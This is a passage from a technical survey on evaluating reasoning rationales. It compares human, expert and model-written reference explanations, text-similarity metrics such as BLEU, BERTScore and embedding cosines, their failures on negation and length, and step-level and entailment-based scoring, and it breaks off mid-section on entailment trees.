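With good examples, GPT-3's explanations easily beat those in CoS-E, matched those in ECQA and came fairly close to those in e-SNLI. It also copied the faults of poor examples, including a stock CoS-E phrase about rivers that "flow trough valleys".

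These preferences measure how plausible an explanation seems, not whether it is sound. When readers rated explanations one at a time, GPT-3's scored higher than those in ECQA or e-SNLI on grammar and generality, but lower on new information and support for the correct answer. Whether readers judged an explanation acceptable had a rank correlation of 0.31 with grammar and only 0.05 with new information. Some of GPT-3's success may therefore come from fluent writing.

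Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat an explanation as the standard merely because a person wrote it. A model's rationale can be better than the reference and still lose marks for differing from it. The gap between CoS-E and ECQA also suggests that the instructions given to annotators matter a great deal.

Crowdworkers may be more useful for approving explanations than for writing them. When GPT-3 wrote one explanation per item, all three raters accepted it for 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA items and 31.5% of the SNLI items. When it wrote five, at least one had the approval of all three raters for 79.5% and 51.2% of the items, respectively. Approving text is quicker than writing it, but this method would still leave almost half of the SNLI items without a reference that all three raters accept.

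### Experts

Difficult questions need writers who can solve them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Contributors had to submit a detailed rationale with every question. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, as well as co-authorship of the paper. The prizes come to $200 per question in the final set, not counting the time experts spent reviewing about 13,000 questions.

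Many errors remained after that review. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the question, answer and rationale of all 2,500 items. Outside experts assessed each part, several leading models made eight attempts at each question, and another group of experts made the final decisions. Only 668 items passed as originally released. The auditors repaired another 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.

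Among the 1,832 items that did not pass at first, invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones. The auditors judged the rationale invalid for 65.9% of these items in mathematics, 66.4% in biology and medicine, and 70.3% in chemistry. In physics they judged 10.9% invalid and were uncertain about another 67.0%. In engineering, the humanities and social sciences, they found almost no rationales definitely invalid and were uncertain about roughly three quarters.

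These percentages do not apply to the whole exam, because they leave out the 668 items that passed. Those items may still have flawed rationales, since a flaw in the rationale alone did not disqualify an item. It is also unclear what was usually wrong with the repaired mathematics rationales. One part of the paper lists the most common defect as missing information, and another lists it as a conflict with established facts. This difference matters because an incomplete reference is much less harmful than a false one.

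The way the exam was built may explain some of the errors. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong reference answer easily meets that condition. Mistakes in the rationales also had no effect on anyone's score, because the rationales aren't graded.

One repaired item concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what fraction of the proposals the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was below 1, on the rationale that graphics processors produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. The auditors changed the answer to exactly 1, as the mathematics of the method implies. An engineer might still defend the original as a description of real hardware, but a model that gave the textbook derivation would have lost marks for both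 its answer and its rationale.

### Models that receive the answer

A model can write reference explanations for thousands of questions at little cost. If it is given the correct answer, its explanation will end with the right conclusion, but it may work backwards from that answer and produce an argument that only looks like a derivation.

*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested such rationales on HotpotQA, with reference reasoning from R4C, and on MuSiQue, whose questions also require several facts. The researchers sorted the questions by whether each model could answer them unaided. They then asked the model to explain the correct answer, once given only the answer and once given the supporting evidence as well.

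The rationales often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the model had answered correctly on its own. They left out key facts, contained faulty reasoning or included irrelevant material. Supplying the evidence helped substantially on HotpotQA/R4C but helped less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue. Some of the mismatched rationales may have been sound alternatives, though these questions usually depend on particular facts, so there are fewer valid ways to reach the answer than in mathematics. Anyone generating references this way should supply the evidence where it exists and still check the result.

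Another approach is to let a model solve questions unaided and keep the solutions with right answers. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, tried this on the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA with Llama-2 7B, a small and now very dated model. It answered 59% correctly, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged only 19% of those correct solutions to have valid rationales. Lucky guesses could account for much of this gap. By the guessing formula, a model that scores 59% on yes-or-no questions has soundly solved only 18% of them, or about 31% of those it got right. The difference between 31% and 19% may reflect faulty reasoning or GPT-4's own mistakes, since its kappa with the researchers' labels was 0.62.

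Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-4 check up to 20 solutions per question until it found one with a valid rationale. They got 1,318 usable examples from 1,603 questions. The questions without a valid rationale were probably among the hardest, so references collected this way would miss some of the most useful cases.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long real-world conversations, describes a more thorough check. A model that had played no part in building the dataset graded all 1,533 items, and people compared its findings with the source conversations. As a result, 67 items were withdrawn, 30 were rebuilt, and unsupported material was removed from 129 reference answers. People also read 119 items that the model had not flagged and found no defective references, which suggests a miss rate below about 2.5%. The audit needed a second pass because its first instructions described some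 of the references incorrectly. *RealCompanion* argues that any dataset published with reasoning should also report how often that reasoning is bad, which seems a reasonable minimum.

### Several valid routes

Even a flawless reference can lead to unfair grades. In the 91 example, a grader that expects the reference's method will fail rationale C, which is sound but reaches the factors differently. A fifth rationale, E, is further from the reference:

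- E: "If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime."

Rationale E relies on Fermat's little theorem. Its reasoning is sound, but it never names a divisor of 91. The table below compares how four grading standards would treat the five rationales, assuming the grader applies each standard correctly.

| Standard | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
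| Same route as the reference | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Same route as the reference or C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Names a divisor other than 1 and 91 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| True premises and valid steps | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The simplest remedy is to add references. Each test pair in e-SNLI has three explanations, but three people often make the same point in different words. The extra explanations then help with differences in wording but not with C or E. References that use different lines of reasoning require writers who know them, and the list may never be complete.

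Requiring only key points gives a model more freedom. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and Wang, 2026) annotates each mathematics problem with a "minimal reasoning skeleton" for this kind of grading. But a list of key points ignores whatever lies between them, so D passes even though it states the factorisation and then contradicts it. A rule against unresolved contradictions, like the one in *PHYRD*, would catch D. E would still fail, because the list requires a divisor that not every proof needs.

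A rubric does not have to specify a route. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) tells a judge to consider whether the premises come from the problem or are correct, whether every inference follows, and whether there are unexplained jumps, and to disregard length. A grader can accept E under these criteria, but has to know Fermat's theorem and check the remainder, whereas a grader with a suitable reference could have compared the two texts. The rubric therefore moves the need for expertise from the reference writer to the grader. Graders can also disagree about what counts as an unexplained jump.

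For most reasoning tasks, the best compromise is probably such a rubric with the reference attached as one example of a good solution. Key points work better when the task prescribes a method, or when the answer depends on a fact that any good explanation must mention.

Sometimes a different but reasonable assumption changes the answer as well as the explanation. Yeadon and colleagues examined a physics question about metal fatigue that required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so they dropped the question. Extra reference explanations would not have helped unless the grader also accepted a second answer.

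### How much detail a reference needs

A reference can be one paragraph, a list of steps, or a set of individual reasons. Experts wrote lists of steps for the medical benchmark MedThink-Bench, and researchers extracted individual reasons from HelpSteer3, a collection of human feedback. A more detailed reference lets a grader give partial credit and identify where a rationale went wrong, but it costs more to produce. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes step-level reference data as scarce and expensive. As one cheaper option, it suggests supplying the correct earlier steps and grading only the next one.

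Extra detail in the reference can also penalise good rationales. Suppose the reference for 91 first showed that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, then gave 7 × 13. Rationale A would match only one of the four steps, even though the other three are unnecessary. The reference should mark such steps as optional.

Finer judgements are harder to make consistently. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, agreement on the first false step rose from 43% to 64% when answers one step apart counted as agreement, so many of the disagreements were between neighbouring steps. Annotators also rated coherence and classified the type of error. They gave the same coherence rating in 92% of judgements and put about three quarters of the errors into two categories. The researchers dropped both questions because the answers provided so little information.

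Narrow questions tend to produce better agreement than general ones. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), two human passes over 50 items agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, on whether a rationale supported its answer. Many of those rationales had been deliberately corrupted, which may have made them easier to judge. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked readers the more general question of which explanation was better, and agreement was between 0.2 and 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa.

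More annotators make the combined verdict steadier. *Acorn* (2024) collected ratings from five people for each of 3,500 explanations. The majority verdict of four raters had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the verdict of all five, compared with 0.86 for three raters and 0.81 for two. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller groups were part of the larger one. *Acorn* also treats some disagreement as a real difference of opinion rather than noise.

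If competent annotators disagree about whether a step is necessary, a grader should not deduct marks for leaving it out. If they disagree about whether a step is true, someone should check the mathematics or the source rather than rely on a majority vote. When Zhai and colleagues could not settle an item, they labelled it uncertain and recorded what kind of expert might resolve it.

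## Comparing whole explanations by text similarity

The easiest way to use a reference rationale is to compute a similarity score between it and the model's rationale. Researchers borrowed most of these scores from machine translation and summarisation. The review *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists several that are widely used wherever a reference explanation exists.

The scores work well for translation. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compared automatic scores with human ratings of translation systems. Even BLEU, which only counts matching words and phrases, had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the ratings for six of the seven languages translated into English. Good translations of a sentence usually resemble each other because they have to stay close to the source, but two good explanations may have little in common, as rationales A and C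 on the 91 question show.

### Counting shared words

The simplest score is unigram F1 (a unigram is a single word). Let m be the number of words that the rationale and the reference share, c the number of words in the rationale and r the number in the reference. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. Then

precision = m / c

recall = m / r

F1, the harmonic mean of the two, simplifies to 2m / (c + r).

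If we ignore case and punctuation and count numbers as words, the reference for 91 has 15 words. D also has 15 and shares 14 of them, so its F1 is 28/30, or 0.93. B has 19 words and shares nine: "91", "has", "a", "divisor", "other", "than", "1", "and" and "itself". (B contains "1" three times and "and" twice, but each counts once because the reference contains it only once.) B's precision is 9/19 and its recall is 9/15, so its F1 is 18/34, or 0.53. A shares only "91", "times" and "it", for an F1 of 6/26, or 0.23. C shares only "91" and "times", for an F1 of 4/30, or 0.13.

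BLEU also counts longer runs of words. In its usual form it takes the precision for single words (p₁) and for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄), and combines them:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the rationale is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter. It is needed because a rationale could get a high precision with just two or three words that are likely to be in the reference. For D, the four precisions are 14/15, 12/14, 10/13 and 8/12, and BLEU is 0.80. A and C share no two consecutive words with the reference, so p₂ is 0 and so is BLEU. In practice, BLEU pools its counts over a whole set of texts, and a smoothed version for single sentences avoids exact zeros.

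ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a form of recall, the length of that series divided by the length of the reference. For B, the series is "91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself", which is the reference's conclusion without its reason.

The table gives all three scores for the four original rationales and for E, the proof by Fermat's little theorem.

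| Rationale | Sound? | Unigram F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.23 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | No | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| C | Yes | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| D | No | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| E | Yes | 0.27 | 0 | 0.20 |

Both unsound rationales outscore all three sound ones on every measure, so any pass mark low enough to accept a sound rationale would also accept D. E's F1 is higher than A's only because E happens to contain "a", "1", "it" and "so".

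Word counts are also bad at detecting reversed causes. "The bridge fell because the cable snapped" and "the cable snapped because the bridge fell" contain exactly the same words, so their unigram F1 is 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that BLEU penalises such swaps only mildly, especially when the clauses are long.

### Comparing embeddings

Zhang and colleagues use an example to show why shared words are a poor guide to meaning. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Their alternative, BERTScore, compares embeddings of individual tokens, which depend on the surrounding words as well as on the token itself.

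The usual measure of how close two embeddings u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in u and v, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

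BERTScore then takes three steps:

1. For each token in the reference, find the most similar token in the rationale. The average of these similarities is the recall.
2. For each token in the rationale, find the most similar token in the reference. The average of these similarities is the precision.
3. Take the harmonic mean of the two, which is the F1.

Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so many users rescale them. Zhang and colleagues scored a million random pairs of sentences, took the average as a baseline b, and converted each raw score x to (x − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50, and a raw score of 0.764 would become −0.18. A negative score means two texts are less alike than the average random pair.

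Embeddings should help A most, because "seven" and "thirteen" can now match "7" and "13". They probably help C much less, since a program would have to work out that 10 minus 3 is 7. They don't help with B's false rule, because B is still about divisors and the calculation doesn't check whether premises are true. D remains almost identical to the reference, and an option that gives rare words more weight could even raise its score, because the two words that differ, "a" and "no", are both common.

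*BLEURT* (2020) introduced a trained scorer of the same name, built on the language model BERT. According to *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), the developers first alter sentences from Wikipedia by deleting words, having BERT fill in blanks, or translating the sentences into another language and back. They train the scorer to predict several things about each original and its altered copy, including their BLEU and BERTScore and whether one implies the other. Finally, they train it on data from the task at hand, typically texts that people have rated. BLEURT could in principle learn to give contradictions low scores, but training on rated translations gives it few examples of faulty proofs.

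The last method computes one embedding for each whole text and passes the rationale if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold. It is easy to build, and some widely used software includes it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines several such programs, including an answer grader in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. That grader accepts an answer if its cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8.

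### Negation

A small word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while barely changing its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about funding for scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of them then raised the cosine to 0.98.

Frias measured the problem more systematically. One program in the study was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". Those two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608, and the program flagged only scores below 0.60. It did even worse at detecting changed quantities, or "must" weakened to "should", than at detecting negation. That is a concern for rationales too, since one wrong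 number can ruin a derivation.

Part of the trouble is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all the words. In Frias's data, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. (On the same measure, D shares 88% with its reference, and A shares 13%.) In comparisons that followed this natural pattern, every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement in 13 of 18 tests.

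Frias also compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. With word overlap matched, the two strongest embedding models scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Good embeddings therefore do contain information about negation, but in ordinary text the effect of shared words outweighs it.

These results come from a small study, with only ten pairs per task for each combination of meaning and word overlap. One person labelled the pairs, and the texts were short instructions rather than explanations. But the results are consistent with a 2019 study by Blagec and colleagues, cited by Frias, in which negated sentences scored higher than genuinely similar ones on every model tested.

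Better training may help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes embedding models on contrasting sets of three sentences that a language model wrote to teach the effects of negation and hedging. Frias tried replacing the cosine with an entailment model, which ranked faithful rewrites above changed ones 83% of the time on the first set of texts, but only 53% on a set written separately.

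### Length and style

Unigram F1 penalises long rationales whatever they contain. A rationale k times as long as its reference cannot score above 2 / (1 + k), even if it includes every word of the reference. At four times the length, the limit is 0.40, which is lower than B's score for its false rule. Recall favours long rationales, because extra words can raise it but never lower it.

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran into the length problem with BERTScore in *FACTPICO*. Two senior medical students rated plain-language summaries of clinical trials and wrote short rationales for their ratings, and several language models did the same. One human rationale read "Comparator (placebo) is mentioned," where the comparator is what a trial compares the new treatment with. A rationale from Llama-2, an open model from Meta, also identified the placebo group as the comparator, but the rescaled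 BERTScore of the pair was −0.182. Joseph and colleagues attribute the low score to the length of Llama-2's rationales, which tended to be much longer than the human ones.

They also found the opposite error. Alpaca, another early open model, often just reworded the rating scale, with phrases such as "The interventions were described accurately". These nearly empty rationales overlapped with the students' rationales, which also used words from the scale.

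The average scores did not separate good graders from bad ones either. For the four main elements of a trial, average BERTScores were 0.15 to 0.19 for GPT-4's rationales and 0.16 to 0.17 for those of Mistral, a small open model. Yet the rank correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' ratings was 0.62 for GPT-4 and only 0.07 for Mistral. In the sample that Joseph and colleagues read, GPT-4's rationales mostly made sense, though some ignored critical errors. Mistral often discussed the original abstract instead of the summary it was supposed to rate. Joseph and colleagues advise against relying solely on comparison with a reference.

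Writing style also affects similarity scores. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) rewrote two comments on pupils' mathematical reasoning more formally without changing their content. Similarity rose by between 17% and 82%, depending on the embedding model, while scores from two language-model judges changed by 5% or less. The researchers tested only two comments, chosen for their low similarity scores, so the percentages start from a low base. Even so, the increase suggests that style could distort comparisons between a chatbot's polished prose and an expert's notes.

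Comparing single steps instead of whole texts reduces the effect of length, but a negated step can still look like a match.

### Arbitrary thresholds

The meaning of a cosine similarity of 0.8 depends on the embedding model, the subject and how much wording the texts share. Frias found that the best threshold for a given model and task moved by 0.11 to 0.56 when the pairs changed from high to low word overlap.

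At LlamaIndex's default threshold of 0.8, the answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers in Frias's data, depending on the embedding model. Frias also tested five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95, taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Frias measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs rejected. A grader that guesses would score 0.5, and the median across all the models, thresholds and tasks was 0.525. The best result was 0.70.

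A threshold tuned on one's own data may not work for other writers. Frias built a version that adjusted for word overlap. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the texts it was fitted to, but 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session.

### Agreement with human ratings

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, made one of the earlier comparisons of automatic metrics with human ratings. Volunteers explained three diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how events affect one another's probabilities, such as how a burglary or an earthquake might set off an alarm. Other people rated some of these explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. BERTScore and BLEURT correlated better with the ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) reports a similar advantage for BERTScore and BLEURT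 on explanations of implicit hate speech.

The raters in the Bayesian network study did not agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, even after Clinciu and colleagues removed the explanations that split the raters most evenly. No automatic score can match such inconsistent ratings well.

Embeddings also had only a relative advantage. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore matched human votes well on grammar, but clearly diverged from them on whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. *Tell Me Why* (2024), a study of fact-checking in public health, describes the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings of explanations as generally quite low.

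Language models now offer an alternative to text similarity. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Using LLMs for Automated Assessment of Student Self–Explanations* (Lekshmi-Narayanan, Hassany and Brusilovsky, 2026) compared three similarity methods with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, at judging whether students had correctly explained individual lines of computer code. The similarity methods compared each explanation with an expert's and used a threshold tuned for the best F1, which here measures the accept-or-reject decisions, not shared words. GPT-3.5 saw the code and the student's explanation but not the expert's. Its best reported F1 was 0.98, compared with 0.72 for the best similarity method.

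However, the published counts show that the two kinds of grader were tested on different sets. The original data contained 1,794 correct explanations and 60 incorrect ones, so the researchers used another language model to write more incorrect ones, to reach 1,794 of each. The counts for the similarity methods add up to the size of this balanced set, while those for the judge add up to the size of the original. On the original set, a grader that accepted every explanation would also have an F1 of 0.98.

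The table separates the two kinds of decision. The last column is balanced accuracy, calculated from the published counts.

| Grader | Correct accepted (%) | Incorrect rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTutor similarity | 92 | 26 | 59 |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 93 | 30 | 61 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 90 | 39 | 64 |
| Judge, "correct" not defined | 99 | 2 | 50 |
| Judge, asked what the line does | 99 | 23 | 61 |
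| Judge, asked why the line is there | 81 | 52 | 66 |

The judge's large lead disappears. One of the two prompts with an F1 of 0.98 caught 14 of the 60 incorrect explanations, and the other caught one. Even the best similarity method accepted 1,094 of the 1,794 incorrect explanations. Tuning for F1 probably made the similarity methods accept more explanations, because F1 doesn't count correct rejections. The rejection rates aren't directly comparable, because most of the incorrect explanations in the balanced set were written by a machine and may be easier or harder to spot than students' mistakes. The study therefore doesn't show that either approach is better.

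*IDEAlign* provides better evidence for judges, though its method also favours them. Experts saw three comments on the same piece of pupils' work and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the other two. Nam and colleagues tested 36 automatic methods on the same choices. They scored each method by Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. If an expert makes one definite choice, the distance is √(1 − √q), where q is the probability the method gave that choice. Giving the three comments equal probability makes q = 1/3 and the distance 0.650.

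On comments about mathematical reasoning, BLEU had an average distance of 0.650, and the two embedding models in the main results had 0.650 and 0.653. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, had 0.541. On feedback about essays, the average distance was 0.493 for guessing, about 0.48 for the embeddings, 0.449 for BLEU and 0.374 for GPT-4.1.

The embeddings may be better than these figures suggest. The judge picked the odd one out directly, five times for each set of comments, so it could give one comment a probability of 1. The similarity methods produced only a score for each pair, which the researchers converted into probabilities. If the three pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the method has identified an odd one out, but the conversion gives that comment a probability of only 36%. Even if the expert agrees, the distance is 0.632, barely better than guessing. Counting how often each method's first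 choice matched the experts' would be a fairer test. By that measure, GPT-4.1 matched the majority of experts on 71% of the easy mathematics cases and 44% of the hard ones, compared with 33% by chance. MedThink-Bench makes a more direct comparison, correlating both kinds of score with medical experts' ratings.

### Where similarity is still useful

Similarity scores are fast and inexpensive to compute, and word-overlap scores give the same result every time. They are useful for deciding which rationales a person should read first, but a high score is not a good reason to skip a rationale. In the self-explanation study, the OpenAI embeddings rejected 10% of the correct explanations and 39% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, they would flag about 207 of the 1,854 original explanations, including about 23 of the 60 incorrect ones. A teacher who read only the flagged explanations would find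 more than a third of the errors by reading about a ninth of the explanations, provided that students' real errors are as easy to flag as the machine-written ones.

Similarity also suits regression tests, which check whether an update to a system has changed its output. The test compares the new output with the previous one and should flag any difference in wording for inspection. It would catch D, because D's F1 is below 1. A test that flags a difference only when the cosine falls below some threshold would repeat the failure of the program that Frias examined.

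Short answers with fixed wording are the easiest to grade by word overlap. If the expected answer is "appeal to ignorance", word overlap will detect it in almost any sentence, and recall is better than F1 because it doesn't penalise the extra words. But word overlap can also give a high score to a wrong answer, even a very short one. If the reference is "not prime" and the model answers "prime", unigram F1 is 0.67, so a test of that kind should require an exact match.

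## Matching explanations step by step

A program can find which part of the reference a rationale left out by splitting both texts into steps and comparing the steps. A similarity score for the two whole texts cannot show this. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early suite of scores that compare texts step by step.

How an explanation is split into steps can affect the result. Simple rules end a step at each full stop or blank line. But Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a model's training influences how it lays out its reasoning, so one model's step may contain as much as three of another's.

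### Alignment scores

Each step gets an alignment value. The program computes the cosine between the step's embedding and that of every step in the other text, keeps the highest, and rescales it:

alignment value = (1 + highest cosine) / 2

The rescaling converts cosines from a −1 to 1 scale to a 0 to 1 scale. It also makes weak matches look stronger, since a cosine of 0 becomes 0.5.

Let a₁ to a_N be the alignment values of the model's N steps with the reference, and b₁ to b_K those of the K reference steps with the model's rationale. Three of the suite's scores are then

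Reasoning Alignment = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

Redundancy = the lowest of a₁ to a_N

Missing Step = the lowest of b₁ to b_K

Higher scores are better for all three, despite the names. A low Redundancy score means the model wrote a step unlike anything in the reference, and a low Missing Step score means the reference has a step unlike anything the model wrote.

Here is an invented case, with made-up cosines, for the question whether 91 is prime:

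| Model's step | Reference 1: "91 equals 7 times 13" | Reference 2: "Neither factor is 1" | Reference 3: "So 91 is not prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "7 times 13 gives 91" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2: "So 7 goes into 91 exactly" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3: "91 is therefore composite" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The highest cosines in the rows are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which give alignment values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95. Reasoning Alignment is their mean, 0.93, and Redundancy is the lowest, 0.90. The highest cosines in the columns are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, which give the reference steps values of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95. Missing Step is the lowest of these, 0.70. Reasoning Alignment hides the gap because it averages only over the steps the model wrote. Missing Step shows it, although 0.70 may not look alarming to someone who doesn't know that unrelated steps can score 0.5.

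Redundancy also misses something. The model's first two steps make nearly the same point, but each resembles the first reference step, so neither looks superfluous. (The suite has separate Repetition scores, which compare the model's steps with one another.)

A program can instead count matches. Suppose two steps match if their cosine is 0.5 or more, and each step can be matched only once. The model's first step matches the first reference step, and its third matches the third. Both second steps are left unmatched, so recall and precision are both 2 out of 3. If steps could be reused, precision would be 3 out of 3, because the model's second step could also match the first reference step.

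Under that rule, a sentence that covers two reference steps, such as "91 equals 7 times 13, and neither factor is 1," can match only one of them. These methods all ignore the order of the steps, so a shuffled rationale gets the same scores as the original.

### Inserted errors and real ones

Golovneva and colleagues tested the suite on two kinds of data. They took correct explanations from six datasets and inserted errors into about half of the explanations, for example by repeating a step or changing an arithmetic operation. For another five datasets, experts marked the errors in explanations that models had written.

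Somers' D measured how well each score separated flawed rationales from intact ones. Across all pairs of one flawed and one intact rationale, D is the share that a score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The suite's alignment scores reached 0.76 to 1.00 on inserted errors but only 0.34 to 0.58 on real ones. Without ties, a D of 0.58 means that the score ranks 79% of pairs correctly.

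Even these figures overstate how well the scores work, because each is the highest result across several scores and types of error. The 1.00 came from a dataset in which the Repetition scores caught every duplicated step, and duplicated steps are among the easiest errors to catch. The figures also come from versions of the scores that compare a rationale with the question and with itself, so they don't directly test Reasoning Alignment or Missing Step.

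The choice of embedding model also mattered. Golovneva and colleagues had trained theirs partly on explanations with inserted errors, which seems to have prepared it poorly for real ones. On all five datasets with real errors, an off-the-shelf embedding model produced better alignment scores, with a D of 0.49 to 0.80.

Step-level scores have the same threshold problem as whole-text similarity. In one comparison, a cut-off of about 0.95 separated altered explanations from the originals in one dataset but would have flagged nearly everything in another, including the unaltered explanations.

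### Adding contradiction and coverage

If the model's last step on the 91 question were "91 is therefore prime", its cosine with "So 91 is not prime" might hardly change. An entailment model is meant to notice. The suite's Self-Consistency score uses one to estimate, for each pair of steps, the probability that they contradict each other:

Self-Consistency = 1 − the highest contradiction probability for any pair of steps

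The formula takes the highest probability instead of the average because one contradiction can ruin an argument. Rationale D should score close to 0, since its second half contradicts its first. But rationale E, the proof that begins "If 91 were prime", could also lose marks if the entailment model treats the supposition as a claim.

The entailment scores had a D of 0.92 on inserted errors in simple science explanations, but 0.33 on those in competition mathematics. On real errors, their D ranged from 0.35 to 0.58, almost exactly the same range as for the alignment scores.

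An entailment model can also compare a rationale with a human one. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, did this for language models acting as judges. The benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. A person compared each pair on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness, and for each criterion chose the better response or a tie and explained the choice. Twelve language models did the same task. The answer here is the judge's verdict on two responses, and the rationale is its explanation.

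Three measures compare the explanations sentence by sentence:

- Support is the average probability that the human rationale implies a sentence in the judge's rationale.
- Contradiction is the average probability that the human rationale contradicts a sentence in the judge's rationale.
- Coverage is the average probability that the judge's rationale implies a sentence in the human one.

Support resembles precision and coverage resembles recall. The table gives the results for five of the judges, as percentages.

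| Judge | Support | Contradiction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.6 | 12.5 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7 | 7.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.8 | 9.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 39.3 |

All the figures are low, so the human rationale neither implied nor contradicted most of what the judges wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts agreed best with people's, had the highest contradiction score of the twelve judges. One possible reason is that it made more definite statements, which the human rationale was more likely to contradict.

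Length affects these scores too. The judges wrote rationales twice as long when they assessed one criterion at a time as when they assessed all five together. The extra sentences mostly made points that the human had not, so average support fell from 22.5 to 12.7, while coverage rose only from 29.4 to 31.1.

Mikhailov and colleagues also checked whether a rationale fits the verdict it accompanies. People read 390 judge rationales in three languages, without seeing the instruction or the responses, and decided which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, these readers chose the judge's verdict for 87% of the rationales and the human label for only 2%. The judges could argue coherently for conclusions that people rejected, so a rationale that fits its verdict is little evidence that the verdict is right.

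Coverage was 36 to 39 when the judge agreed with the human label and 21 to 23 when it didn't. Part of that gap probably comes from how coverage is measured, since a human's statement that response B is better cannot follow from a rationale that favours A.

Mikhailov and colleagues did not check support, contradiction or coverage against human ratings, and they acknowledge that a human rationale may omit other valid reasons. The entailment model recovered the human verdict from human rationales with 81% to 88% accuracy in six of the languages, but with only 56% in Yoruba. It classified all 13 Yoruba rationales stating that response B was best in every respect as favouring A. The researchers left Yoruba out of these measures, but a tester who skipped that check would not have known to do so.

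### Scoring a tree of reasoning

Sentence-by-sentence measures ignore how the steps depend on one another. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset that records these dependencies as trees for 1,840 school science questions. The leaves of each tree are known facts, and the root is a statement of the question and its answer. Each step between them combines two or more statements into a conclusion. For example, "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" and a rule about light hitting reflective objects together imply that a mirror reflects light. Trained annotators spent about 20 minutes on each question.

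To grade a model's tree, the program first pairs its intermediate conclusions with those in the reference tree, according to how many leaf facts they share. It then checks three things:

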